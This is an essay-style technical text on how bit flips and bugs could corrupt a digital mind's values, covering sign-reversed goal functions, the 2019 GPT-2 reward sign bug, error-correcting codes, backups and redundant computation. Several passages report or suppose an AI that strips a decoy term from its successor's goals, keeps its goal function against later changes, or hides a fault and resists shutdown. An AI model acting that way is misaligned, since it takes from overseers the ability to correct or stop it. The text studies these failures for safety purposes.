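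Most of these flips would be harmless because ordinary language is redundant. A single flip can turn the "t" in "do not lie" into a "d", but anyone who reads "do nod lie" will recognise the misprint. Flips in numbers are riskier because the altered sentence can still look correct. One flip changes the digit 1 to 9, so a rule that permits a 1% risk of killing a bystander could then permit a 9% risk.

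Such a small file is easy to protect. The mind's operators could store thousands of copies and compare them every time the mind consulted one. But the file has an effect only if the mind looks it up, understands it and cares about its contents, and those dispositions are stored elsewhere. A flipped bit in an address might make the program open the wrong file. The mind could also learn to interpret the same words differently, and extra copies wouldn't prevent that.

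| Where the values are | Bits that hold them | Worst likely effect of one flip | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through an emulated brain | Up to 6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Disruption of values and abilities together | The whole brain |
| In the toy agent's goal function | About 16,000 | Reversal of every choice | The function and the code that uses it |
| In a file of 50,000 words | 2.4 million | A plausible but wrong rule | The file and the mind's grasp of it |

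### Outcomes worse than death

An AI that stopped caring about people might kill them all to use their resources for something else, while one that understood human values completely and pursued the opposite might keep them alive to suffer. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* is about the second possibility. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. His principle is that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome, so that no simple accident can turn one into the other.

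An AI that maximises V, an exact description of human values, would violate the principle because its design is almost identical to that of an AI that maximises −V. A cosmic ray could flip the sign if the engineers had allowed single-bit errors to have such large effects. The AI would also be vulnerable to threats, because knowing the worst possible outcome means knowing the most effective threat that anyone could make against it.

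Yudkowsky does not ask designers to keep an AI as far from ordinary catastrophes as from fates worse than death. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is similarly close to one that would destroy it, because a great many goals lead to destruction. Far fewer goals lead to fates worse than death, since an AI would have to aim for them specifically. Designers can therefore reasonably try to stay well away from them.

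One apparent solution is to add a decoy term W to the goal function:

U = V + W.

W makes some meaningless thing count as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long code written on it. As long as the AI works properly, it makes no such papers and loses nothing by avoiding them. If the sign of U flips, it fills the universe with them, which would still kill everyone but would not involve torturing anyone.

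The decoy has to compete with torture for the AI's resources. If a single sheet of paper counted as the full disaster, a reversed AI could print one and then cause human suffering as well. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* makes a similar point about extortion and suggests a decoy that gets worse without limit as its size increases. The decoy also doesn't protect against an error inside V. If only V changes sign, the AI maximises −V + W, so it avoids the papers and pursues the worst outcomes for people.

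Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail for a different reason. A capable AI would realize that nobody has any reason to make the papers except that U penalizes them, so it could best prevent them by removing W from its successor's goals. The designers could instead choose a harmless event that would happen occasionally anyway, which would give the AI a reason to keep W. But they would have to set the event's weight carefully, or the AI would neglect V to prevent the event.

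Baumann thinks the problem could be overcome, because an AI could value keeping its goal function, including the decoy, for its own sake. It is unclear how to build this in without also blocking changes the AI might later have good reason to make. Baumann also quotes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, that needs no decoy. The goal function gives one excellent outcome a score of 1, a second excellent outcome −1 and everything else 0. A flipped sign would make the AI aim for the second outcome. This protects against only one kind of error, and it requires a description of two excellent outcomes.

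For early systems, Yudkowsky prefers to leave out the worst outcomes. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. People labelling examples for it would use the same label for death and for anything worse. Flipping the sign of its goal function, even after deleting parts of it, would not direct the AI to anything worse than extinction, because it would lack the information to tell such outcomes apart from death. The drawback is that nobody could ask it to learn human values in full.

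An emulated person could not meet this standard, since any adult knows what torture is. She would be protected instead by having no single plus or minus sign that controls how she uses that knowledge.

### The sign error of 2019

In 2019 a programming mistake reversed the goal of a real system. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a style that people preferred, for example with positive feeling. People compared sample continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to maximise

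R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability GPT-2 gives its continuation, and ρ is the probability it gave that continuation before this extra training. The second term is a penalty that keeps the text close to natural language, and β sets its strength.

A revision of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Presumably the first flip applied to the whole of R and turned the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, and the second flip turned it back. Judging by the result, GPT-2 was in effect maximising

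R′ = −r − β log(π/ρ),

which rewards fluent text that people dislike. The instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that the people who rated the text should have had a way to stop the training, like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

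GPT-2 behaved like the toy agent with a reversed total, since it stayed fluent but used that fluency toward the wrong goal. This is only weak evidence about hardware errors, because the bug affected training throughout, and a full run used two million practice texts. A passing hardware error in one calculation of the reward would have affected a single text. To do the same damage, a bit flip would have to hit something lasting, such as the program code or a stored sign. Error-correcting memory could have repaired that flip, but not the programmers' mistake. The danger also ended with training, because the finished model wrote text without calculating a reward, which left no sign to flip.

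### Would anyone notice in time?

An AI with reversed values might misbehave so obviously that its developers would switch it off. In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant considers an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of its intended goal. The participant puts the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and would go lower if not for a general distrust of very small probabilities. The participant thinks the system would most likely fail to learn anything, and that if it did learn, it would misbehave long before it was clever enough to hide the problem or resist being switched off.

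Another participant replies that the mistake has already happened at a major AI company, and that greater care might make a repeat only about ten times less likely. Developers could also be negligent, or an AI could learn faster than they expect.

The error could also come after training, when the system already has its abilities. The sceptical participant accepts that a sign error could be dangerous if developers gave a goal written as code to an AI that already knew a great deal about the world, but doubts that anyone will build AI that way. Large language models support this doubt, since their dispositions and skills are in the same weights. A system that keeps learning from a reward while in use would be more exposed, because someone could reverse the meaning of a setting in its database years after the last test.

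Hardware errors give more reason to worry that a system's values could reverse late in its life. Programmers introduce bugs when they change the code, and they can test the system after each change, but a bit can flip at any time. If a system is tested for one year and then runs for five hundred, more than 99% of its bit flips will come after the tests.

An explicit goal function makes a late reversal easy to detect. Before every important decision, the program could score two reference outcomes, such as a good meal and a house fire, and shut down if the fire scored higher. The check would have to use the same stored sign and comparison code as real decisions, or it might miss the error. Such a simple check would reveal very little about a mind with distributed values, just as it would have revealed little about EVR, the accountant whose character changed after brain surgery but who would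 have passed it easily.

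## Keeping a stored mind free of errors

An emulated person's values would be spread through her whole brain, so her keepers would have to preserve all of her data. This is easiest while she is not running and exists only as a checkpoint, because a checkpoint is not supposed to change. Any difference between two copies of it is an error, whereas a change in a running mind could be something she has learned.

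Error-correcting codes and voting among copies can make the loss of individual bits extremely unlikely, and backups in different places can do the same for the loss of data when whole machines fail. Both protections depend on failures being independent, and it is hard to measure how likely a single fault is to damage every copy at once.

### Finding the flipped bit

Repairing single errors takes less extra storage than keeping three copies of everything. A bit has only two possible values, so once a computer knows which bit flipped, it can flip it back. The extra storage therefore only has to hold enough information to locate the error.

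Richard Hamming of Bell Labs worked out how to do this after seeing the trouble errors caused in early computers. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two machines that had 8,900 relays between them. Two or three relays failed each day. The machines could detect a failure but not correct it, so they often stopped mid-calculation when running unattended at night and at weekends.

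One of Hamming's codes stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and three check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The computer sets each check bit so that it and the data bits it covers together contain an even number of 1s.

| Check | Position of the check bit | Positions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Second | 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Third | 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Suppose the data bits are 1100. The first group has two 1s, in positions 3 and 5, so its check bit is 0. The second group has a single 1, in position 3, and the third has a single 1, in position 5, so their check bits are both 1. The complete word is 0111100.

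If the fifth bit flips, the word becomes 0111000. When the computer counts the 1s again, the first and third groups are odd and the second is even. It writes 1 for odd and 0 for even, going from the third group to the first, and gets 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the error. The method works because every position belongs to a different combination of groups, and only position 5 is in the first and third but not the second. Three checks have eight possible results, one for each of the seven positions and one for "no error".

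This code fails when two bits flip. If bits 5 and 6 both flip, the word reads 0111010 and the checks give 011, or 3. The computer then flips bit 3, which was right, and the data changes from 1100 to 0010 without any warning. Hamming added an eighth bit that makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. One flip makes that number odd, and a second makes it even again. If the group checks fail while the total is even, two bits are wrong, and the computer can report the problem instead of making it worse.

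Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. To locate one error among m data bits, the number of check bits c must satisfy

2<sup>c</sup> ≥ m + c + 1.

Seven check bits are enough to correct any single-bit error in 64 data bits, and an eighth allows the computer to detect double errors. This SEC-DED code, common in server memory, adds 12.5% to the storage, while two extra copies of the data would add 200%. Chipkill codes can reconstruct all the bits that one chip contributes to a word if that chip fails.

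An emulation of 8,000 terabytes would fill 10<sup>15</sup> words of 64 data bits. Suppose the bits flip independently at 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day, roughly the rate measured in Barcelona, and the computer repairs every word once a day. Two bits in the same word would then flip on the same day about once every five years, and the code would report the error.

### What Shannon's theorem promises

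Storing data is a form of communication across time instead of space. MacKay (2003) uses this comparison to introduce information theory, with the example of a disk drive that flips 10% of its bits. Engineers could build a better drive or add an error-correcting code to the bad one. If they stored three copies of each bit and took a majority vote, about 3% of the bits would still be wrong. They would need about 60 copies to get down to one error in 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which is roughly the rate a drive needs to handle a gigabyte a day for ten years without a mistake.

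This might suggest that near-perfect reliability always requires an enormous amount of storage. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that it does not. Every noisy channel has a capacity C, and as long as data makes up a smaller share than C of the stored bits, a suitable code can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. If each bit flips independently with probability f, the capacity is

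C = 1 − f log<sub>2</sub>(1/f) − (1 − f) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − f)).

For the drive that flips 10% of its bits, C is about 0.53. *Three Concepts* (Myllymäki and Tirri, 2005) points out that two such drives could therefore replace the 60. Two would still be enough if the target were one error in 10<sup>24</sup> bits.

The proportion of errors is more predictable in a longer block of data. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, a block of ten bits may easily contain no errors or three. A block of a million bits will almost always contain between 99,000 and 101,000, so a code that can correct slightly more than 101,000 errors will almost never fail.

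Memory has a far lower error rate than MacKay's drive. At 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> flips per bit per day, the formula implies that a day's errors in the 8,000-terabyte emulation could be corrected with about 4.5 megabytes of extra data, roughly enough to record where the day's 960,000 flips occurred. Real memory uses much more, mainly because it has to work with short words. If a single code covered the whole brain, the computer would have to read the whole brain to check one connection.

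Shannon's theorem shows that good codes exist but does not provide a way to construct them. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that the best modern codes come close to the theoretical limit. The formula for C also requires the flips to be independent. Errors that arrive in large bursts can exceed what the code was designed to correct, even if the average rate is low.

The longer data sits uncorrected, the larger f becomes, and when f reaches one half, C is zero. After a billion years at the Barcelona rate, the average bit would have flipped more than five times and practically nothing of the original could be recovered, so someone has to correct errors during storage.

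### Repairing errors before they accumulate

Scrubbing means regularly reading stored data and repairing any errors. It matters most for data that has not been read for a long time, where one error can go unnoticed until a second makes the data impossible to repair. *Keeping Bits Safe* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes a study of 1.5 million disk drives from the storage company NetApp that found over 400,000 cases of silent corruption in 41 months. More than 30,000 of them were detected only when the system needed the corrupted data to recover from another failure.

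It is possible to calculate how much scrubbing and how many copies a stored mind needs. Suppose its keepers hold N copies of every bit, where N is odd, and every D days they set all the copies to the majority value. If each copy flips at a rate of r per day, the chance that a particular copy is wrong when the vote takes place is about rD. The vote gives the wrong answer if at least k copies are wrong, where

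k = (N + 1)/2.

There are C(N,k) ways to choose which k copies fail. For example, C(3,2) = 3, because any of three pairs could be the bad one. Each choice has a probability of about (rD)<sup>k</sup>, so a vote on one bit fails with a probability of about C(N,k) × (rD)<sup>k</sup>. Over T days there are T/D votes on each of B bits, so the expected number of lost bits is

L ≈ B × (T/D) × C(N,k) × (rD)<sup>k</sup>.

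The chance of losing nothing is e<sup>−L</sup>. MacKay's exact formula for a single vote also includes cases where more than k copies are wrong, but these are negligible when rD is tiny.

For the woman whose emulation lasts five hundred years, B is 6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> and T is 182,500. With three copies and daily repair, she would lose about eight bits. If her keepers compared the three copies only once, at the end, she would lose about 1.4 million. With five copies and daily repair, the expected loss is 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> bits, so she would almost certainly lose none.

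If the wrong value wins a vote, the computer writes it into every copy, including those that were right, so comparing the copies later won't reveal the error. Her keepers could then recover the bit only from an older copy that had not taken part in the vote.

Scrubbing also has practical limits. *Keeping Bits Safe* estimates that checking a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) in a month would take three gigabit network connections running at full speed. Checking one copy of the emulation every day would take 240 times that capacity. This is manageable if the data is spread over thousands of machines that each check their own part, but not if it sits in one archive with a slow connection. Frequent reading also adds wear to the equipment, and a mistake in the repair process can damage data.

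### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that digital error correction could preserve a mind's values for millions or billions of years, and it links to a calculation from an online discussion of the paper. A reader had asked how much longer a petabyte of data would have to be to keep the chance of any error in a billion years below 1%.

A petabyte is 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and a billion years is 3.65 × 10<sup>11</sup> days. The calculation uses 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> flips per bit per day, with a majority vote once a day. With a single copy, only 0.4% of the bits would get through without flipping at least once. Three copies are much better but would still lose about two million bits. With five copies, three have to be wrong on the same day, so k is 3 and C(5,3) is 10:

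L ≈ 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 3.65 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10 × (1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0001.

The petabyte therefore has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without error. The emulation is eight times as large, so its expected loss would be about 0.0008 bits.

The expected loss in this formula grows with the cube of the error rate. If bits flip a hundred times as often, at 1.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per day, the expected loss is a million times greater. That rate is within the range recorded on Google's servers in a count that included every repeated error.

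| Copies | Flips per bit per day | Repair | Expected losses in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | Daily | 2 million |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | Daily | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Daily | 99 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Hourly | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Daily | 0.0000005 |

Hourly repair reduces the expected number of lost bits from 99 to 0.17, which still leaves a 16% chance of losing at least one. Two additional copies bring the expected number below 0.000001. If errors are independent, a few more copies can therefore compensate for a high error rate, so a pessimistic estimate of that rate is not a serious objection to long-term storage.

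The calculation assumes that somebody will supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware for a billion years. It does not apply to a disk left unattended in a vault. If such a disk gradually loses its magnetism, all its bits fade together, including those of any code stored on it. The calculation also assumes that errors in the voting itself are negligible, which depends on how reliably the computer calculates.

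### Losing whole copies

A fire could destroy all five copies in one building, so the same calculation adds backups in different parts of the world. It assumes that there are five sites, that each has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and that the keepers notice and replace every loss within a day. The data would disappear only if all five sites failed on the same day. The chance of that is 10<sup>−15</sup> per day, or about 0.04% over a billion years. With five copies of each bit at each of five sites, a petabyte of data takes up 25 petabytes.

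Losing a copy in a data centre fire is easier to recover from than a flipped bit, because it is obvious which copy is gone. A single surviving copy is enough to restore the rest, whereas correcting a flipped bit by voting requires a majority of good copies. Engineers can make corrupted copies easier to identify by storing a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, with each copy. A copy that no longer matches its checksum is suspect, so two copies can do a job that would otherwise take three. However, *Keeping Bits Safe* points out that the checksum consists of ordinary bits that can be corrupted too.

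No fixed number of backups is enough to last forever, because if there is any constant chance of losing every copy in the same year, it will eventually happen. Eubanks (2008) showed in *Survival Strategies* that data can survive forever if one copy is added each year and losses are independent. Even if every copy had a 50% chance of being lost each year, the data would have about a 29% chance of surviving forever. Most of the danger comes in the first few years, when there are few copies.

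A far slower rate of growth is also enough. In Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, each copy has a probability µ of being lost in each time step, and the keepers replace lost copies from the survivors. With N(t) copies at step t, the probability of losing them all in that step is µ<sup>N(t)</sup>, so the probability of surviving forever is

P = (1 − µ<sup>N(1)</sup>) × (1 − µ<sup>N(2)</sup>) × (1 − µ<sup>N(3)</sup>) × …

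If N never changes, every factor is the same number below 1, and the product shrinks to zero. It stays above zero if the risks in all the steps add up to a finite total. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that this happens when the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time,

N(t) = log<sub>a</sub>(t), with 1 < a < 1/µ.

The condition on a makes the risk at step t equal to 1/t<sup>b</sup> for some b greater than 1, so the risks over all steps have a finite sum. The riskier the copies are, the faster their number has to grow. If each copy has a 1% risk per step, the keepers must add a copy before the data's age grows a hundredfold. At a 50% risk, they must add one before it doubles.

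Suppose that the risk is 1% and the keepers maintain 1 + log<sub>10</sub>(t) copies. That means one copy at the first step, two at the tenth, three at the hundredth, and ten after a billion steps. Treating the number of copies as continuous, the risk at step t is

0.01<sup>1 + log<sub>10</sub>(t)</sup> = 0.01/t<sup>2</sup>.

The risks add up to 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.016, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. More than half of the total risk falls in the first step, when there is only one copy. In practice the keepers need a whole number of copies. The chance of surviving forever falls to about 90% if they always round down and rises to about 99% if they always round up.

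An emulated person with a finite lifespan would not need a growing number of backups. If each copy had a 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all three copies in the same year would be one in a million, or 0.05% over five centuries. The finding that the number of copies need only grow logarithmically matters for claims about billions of years, because it means random losses do not force a civilisation to devote more and more of its resources to copying. With ten copies and a 1% risk of losing each one per time step, the keepers would have to replace one about every ten steps.

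### When copies fail together

Even ordinary computer memory badly violates the assumption that bit flips are independent. If the assumption held, SEC-DED would fail to correct an error in the emulation about once every five years. At the rate observed in the MareNostrum 3 supercomputer, which used a stronger code, the emulation would have about seven uncorrected errors a day, over ten thousand times as many. This is probably because two wrong bits in a word often come from a single fault.

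Similar evidence comes from disks. Researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote large files to its storage systems and checked them over six months. Most of the systems were RAID arrays, groups of disks that hold redundant data so that they can survive if a disk fails. *Keeping Bits Safe* reports that about 1.2 billionths of the data was still permanently corrupted. That works out to about 7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per day, the same order of magnitude as the flip rate in Barcelona's unprotected memory. The rate should have been far lower if the RAID arrays had worked as simple theory suggests. Another study Rosenthal cites examined the full range of RAID algorithms then in use and found flaws in all of them that could lead to data loss.

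Keepers can make small hardware faults nearly independent by putting the copies on different chips, in different machines and in different buildings. *AGI and Lock-in* considers independence a fair assumption for such faults, but not for large accidents. If a meteor hits a computer, no code inside that computer can save the data. Storing copies far apart protects against such accidents, and *AGI and Lock-in* argues that once there are copies all over the world, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

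But copies on different continents may still run the same software. For a stored mind, this is the most worrying source of common-mode failure, because a program that can repair every copy can also damage every copy. If a bug in an update made the scrubbing program misread one type of number, the program would find "errors" in good data, write the wrong values everywhere and report that all the copies agree. An operator with access to all the sites could do the same by mistake, and an attacker could do it on purpose and might even choose which parts of the person to change.

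Rosenthal recommends storing the copies on different kinds of systems, so that a bug in one does not affect the others. This costs more than buying and running many identical systems, so organisations with a lot of data tend to have less independent copies. Keepers could also store some copies on media that the repair program can read but not overwrite. A bug could then corrupt the working copies without destroying the record of what they contained.

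Sandberg and Armstrong suggest a similar approach to errors in the system that manages the copies. The keepers could run several independent management systems, each with its own set of copies, and another system above them to replace any that fail. The number of management systems would also need to grow only with the logarithm of time. But each added layer can have design faults of its own, and the scheme doesn't protect against outside events that affect everything. Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to be the main danger in practice, and they write that adding copies stops helping beyond a certain point.

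Partial dependence between copies is much less of a problem than complete dependence. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a case in which a fraction q of M copies always survive or perish together and the rest are independent. To be as safe as N independent copies, the keepers need

M = (N − 1)/(1 − q).

If half of the copies share the same fate, 18 copies are as safe as ten independent ones. But no number of copies can compensate for a constant risk ε that destroys them all. Eubanks shows that the chance of surviving n years is then at most

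(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>,

which approaches zero as n grows.

Suppose a software fault has a one in 100,000 chance each year of ruining every copy of the woman's data. Over five hundred years, the risk is about 0.5%, which may be acceptable but is about ten million times the risk that random flips would defeat her five copies. Over a million years, the fault would be practically certain to occur. The 99.99% figure for the petabyte is therefore only the probability that it survives random bit flips, and its chance of surviving everything else could be much lower. To preserve a mind for a billion years, its keepers would have to continually find and reduce the common-mode risks.

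### Testing storage that almost never fails

A buyer storing a mind for centuries would like proof that the storage is good enough. Rosenthal, who worked on digital preservation at Stanford University's libraries, argues that such proof is practically impossible to obtain. He starts with the modest goal of keeping a petabyte for a century with a 50% chance that every bit survives.

Rosenthal first assumes that independent flips are the only problem, so that bits behave like radioactive atoms. Each bit then has a half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped. For all 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits to have an even chance of lasting 100 years, the half-life has to be

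8 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 100 = 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> years,

or about 60 million times the age of the universe.

To check whether a product meets this standard, the buyer could fill a thousand one-petabyte systems with known data, wait a year and read everything back. A product that just met the standard would show only about five flips among 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> bits. By chance, the count could easily be two or ten instead, so the test would leave a lot of doubt, and it would cost ten times as much as the system the buyer wanted. CERN's results imply a half-life of at most 200 million years, which is billions of times too short.

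Manufacturers' reliability figures are of limited help. Sun Microsystems said that one of its storage systems had a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years, a number that came from a model of how the parts fail. Even if that average were right, the early risk could be large. If three of ten systems lost data in their first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million, the average would still be 2.4 million years. The average also doesn't show whether a typical loss is a kilobyte or the entire archive. Models of this kind usually assume that failures are independent and that software has no bugs, so Rosenthal treats their results as the lowest rate of loss to expect.

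*Bit Preservation*, an earlier paper by Rosenthal, acknowledges that the half-life is a crude measure. *Beating Bit-Rot*, a set of notes on digital storage, objects that the assumption of uncorrelated bits is misleading and proposes that the chance of losing data need not depend on how much data there is. If entire disks fail, for example, an array of a hundred large disks has about as many failures as an array of a hundred small ones. This is a fair criticism of the number 8 × 10<sup>17</sup>, but it does not make reliability easier to prove. If losses come from rare events that destroy a lot of data at once, a one-year test is even less likely to include one.

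A mind can also tolerate more errors than Rosenthal's petabyte, since it could probably lose many scattered bits without harm. Its keepers would only need to know that losses stay below some tolerable level. Ordinary tests can confirm moderate reliability, but not a claim like the one about a billion years. With five copies and daily repair, a thousand petabytes would lose one bit in about ten billion years, so observers would have no realistic chance of seeing a failure.

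The keepers could still look for near misses. In the petabyte example, a vote fails when three of the five copies of a bit are wrong. If flips are independent, two of the five should be wrong on the same day only about once in 150 years. The computer can log every such case, because the other three copies outvote the bad ones. If the log shows several double errors in the first year, the flips are not independent, and the keepers can look for the shared cause while the data is still intact. An empty log is less informative, because a fault that corrupts all five copies in the same way produces no disagreement to record.

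## Keeping a running mind free of errors

Reliable storage can preserve a checkpoint for centuries, including any wrong results it contains. Check bits and scrubbing cannot detect that a processor got a sum wrong, and the next calculation starts from the wrong result.

When a mind is learning, such a mistake can become a lasting part of it. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the results of individual calculations while training two small language models. Some errors made the models' predictions much worse at first, but the effects faded as training went on. Errors in the calculations that set how strongly earlier words influence the next one were harder to notice at the time but left the largest differences at the end. If digital minds behave similarly, keepers who watch only for sudden changes may mostly catch errors whose effects would have faded anyway.

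### Voting at every step

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could give reliable answers if each of its parts sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed this was possible because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts.

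Without protection, errors build up quickly. Suppose a circuit passes a bit along a chain of parts, and each part flips it with probability ε. After s steps, the chance that the bit is right is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)<sup>s</sup>.

If each part fails one time in a thousand, the bit has only a 57% chance of being right after a thousand steps, and that chance approaches 50% as the steps continue.

Von Neumann's remedy was to give the same input to three identical machines and pass on the answer that at least two of them produce. The part that takes the vote can fail too. If each answer is wrong with probability η and the voter fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

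η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong. If each voter fails one time in a thousand, an error level of 10% falls to 2.9% after one round of voting, 0.35% after two and about 0.1% after three. It can't fall much further, because the last voter still fails one time in a thousand.

Voting helps only if ε is below a threshold. With three inputs, the threshold is one sixth, and above it each round of voting brings the answers closer to random. Von Neumann's proof for arbitrary circuits needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Later researchers found sharp thresholds for larger voters with an odd number of inputs, as *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) recounts.

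The construction in that proof was impractical, since each additional step in the longest chain roughly tripled the number of parts. A calculation with 160 consecutive steps would have needed about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> parts. Von Neumann therefore designed a second scheme in which a bundle of wires carries each bit. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra circuits push the bundle back towards all on or all off. With parts that fail one time in 200, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear result 2.7% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 does so less than once in a billion operations.

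Von Neumann applied his calculation to a brain, assuming 10<sup>13</sup> parts that each act ten times a second. To limit serious errors to one every 10,000 years, the brain would need bundles of about 28,000 wires. Accepting one every six months would reduce that only to about 23,000. He doubted that brains work this way. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

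### Why the cost grows slowly

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a simpler version for computers. Engineers divide a computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and use the most common output as the input to the next part. Each copy can have its own voter, the component that picks the most common output, so a faulty voter affects only one copy, and the next vote corrects the error.

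Adding copies reduces the error rate exponentially. If each of N copies goes wrong at a given step with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most (4p)<sup>N/2</sup>. Over w steps, the chance of at least one wrong majority is therefore at most

w × (4p)<sup>N/2</sup>.

To keep this below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to have

N = 2 log(w/δ) / log(1/(4p)).

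The number of copies, N, grows with the logarithm of w. The machine carries out each of the w operations N times, so the total work grows as w log w. If each copy fails one time in a thousand and the limit is 1%, seven copies are enough for a million operations and 13 for a trillion.

Modern processors are far more reliable than that. Suppose the woman's emulation runs at natural speed on 14,000 GPUs and advances in steps of a millisecond. At the error rate from the neutron-beam tests, a GPU makes a mistake in about one step in 100 billion. Over five hundred years the emulation would have about 2.2 million mistakes. If three GPUs did each GPU's work and voted after every step, the expected number of wrong votes would be

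2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 3 × (10<sup>−11</sup>)² ≈ 0.00007.

The calculation assumes that every processor has the same small, constant risk of error. Von Neumann called his version of this assumption unrealistic, and the defective machines that Ma and colleagues tested support him, since their error rates differed widely and the errors came in bursts. Voting can still correct the errors of a single bad machine indefinitely, but it fails if two of the three machines share a defect and make the same mistake. The keepers would therefore have to watch for a machine that often loses the vote and replace it before another goes bad.

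Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, points out that von Neumann assumed the wiring between parts never fails, even though his circuits need long and intricate connections. Gács proved that a row of simple identical cells, each connected only to its neighbours, can compute reliably even if every cell sometimes makes a mistake. Voting among neighbours isn't enough in such a row, because two adjacent wrong cells outvote the healthy cell on either side and stay wrong. Gács's cells form blocks, and blocks of blocks, that keep rebuilding this structure when errors damage it. A digital mind's repair program would also run on fallible hardware, and the proof shows that such a program can, in principle, repair itself.

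### Why healthy copies have to agree exactly

A vote has a clear winner only if the healthy copies all produce the same answer. This is easy to arrange for a calculator, but two copies of a mind can diverge even when neither has a fault.

Randomness is one cause of divergence between copies. An emulation that includes the brain's unreliable synapses would use random numbers to decide which signals get through. All copies must start from the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence, and use the sequence in the same order. They also need the same sensory input at the same simulated moment.

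Another cause is rounding. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the 16-bit format described earlier can hold only even numbers, so the order of addition changes the answer:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and some programs add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Two healthy GPUs may then give slightly different totals.

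Small differences in rounding wouldn't matter in most software, but a simulated brain amplifies them. One extra spike changed the activity of Izhikevich and Edelman's whole model within about a second. If three copies of the woman ran for a few seconds with different rounding, each might be in a healthy state, but no two states would match. A computer that took a majority vote on each bit would make things worse by mixing the three into a state that none of them had been in.

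The copies therefore have to run deterministically, meaning that the same starting point and input always produce the same bits. Developers of language models already enforce this for some calculations. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training runs in which many groups of processors each held a copy of the model and were supposed to update it identically. The developers regularly compared the copies using hashes, short fingerprints calculated from all the weights. These checks mainly catch faulty arithmetic, and in one run the developers traced silent corruption to a single machine. The checks also exposed several calculations that gave varying results without any hardware fault. The developers fixed these by switching to deterministic algorithms.

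Exact agreement is harder to achieve on different kinds of hardware. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, repeated 44 typical calculations on one GPU and got identical bits every time, but warns that this may not hold for another GPU or software version. Keepers who store a mind on varied systems to avoid common-mode failures may therefore be unable to use voting across those systems. They could avoid this problem by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order as long as the totals fit in the available space.

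Analog chips can't meet the requirement because they represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents, and no two chips will produce exactly the same voltage. Keepers could use the middle value from three chips, which would remove a large error but not a small one. A digital circuit turns a slightly weak 1 back into a full 1, but an analog circuit has no standard level to return to, so small errors can accumulate. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that the usual methods of error correction assume discrete numbers, and that digital computers can simulate analog ones to any desired precision.

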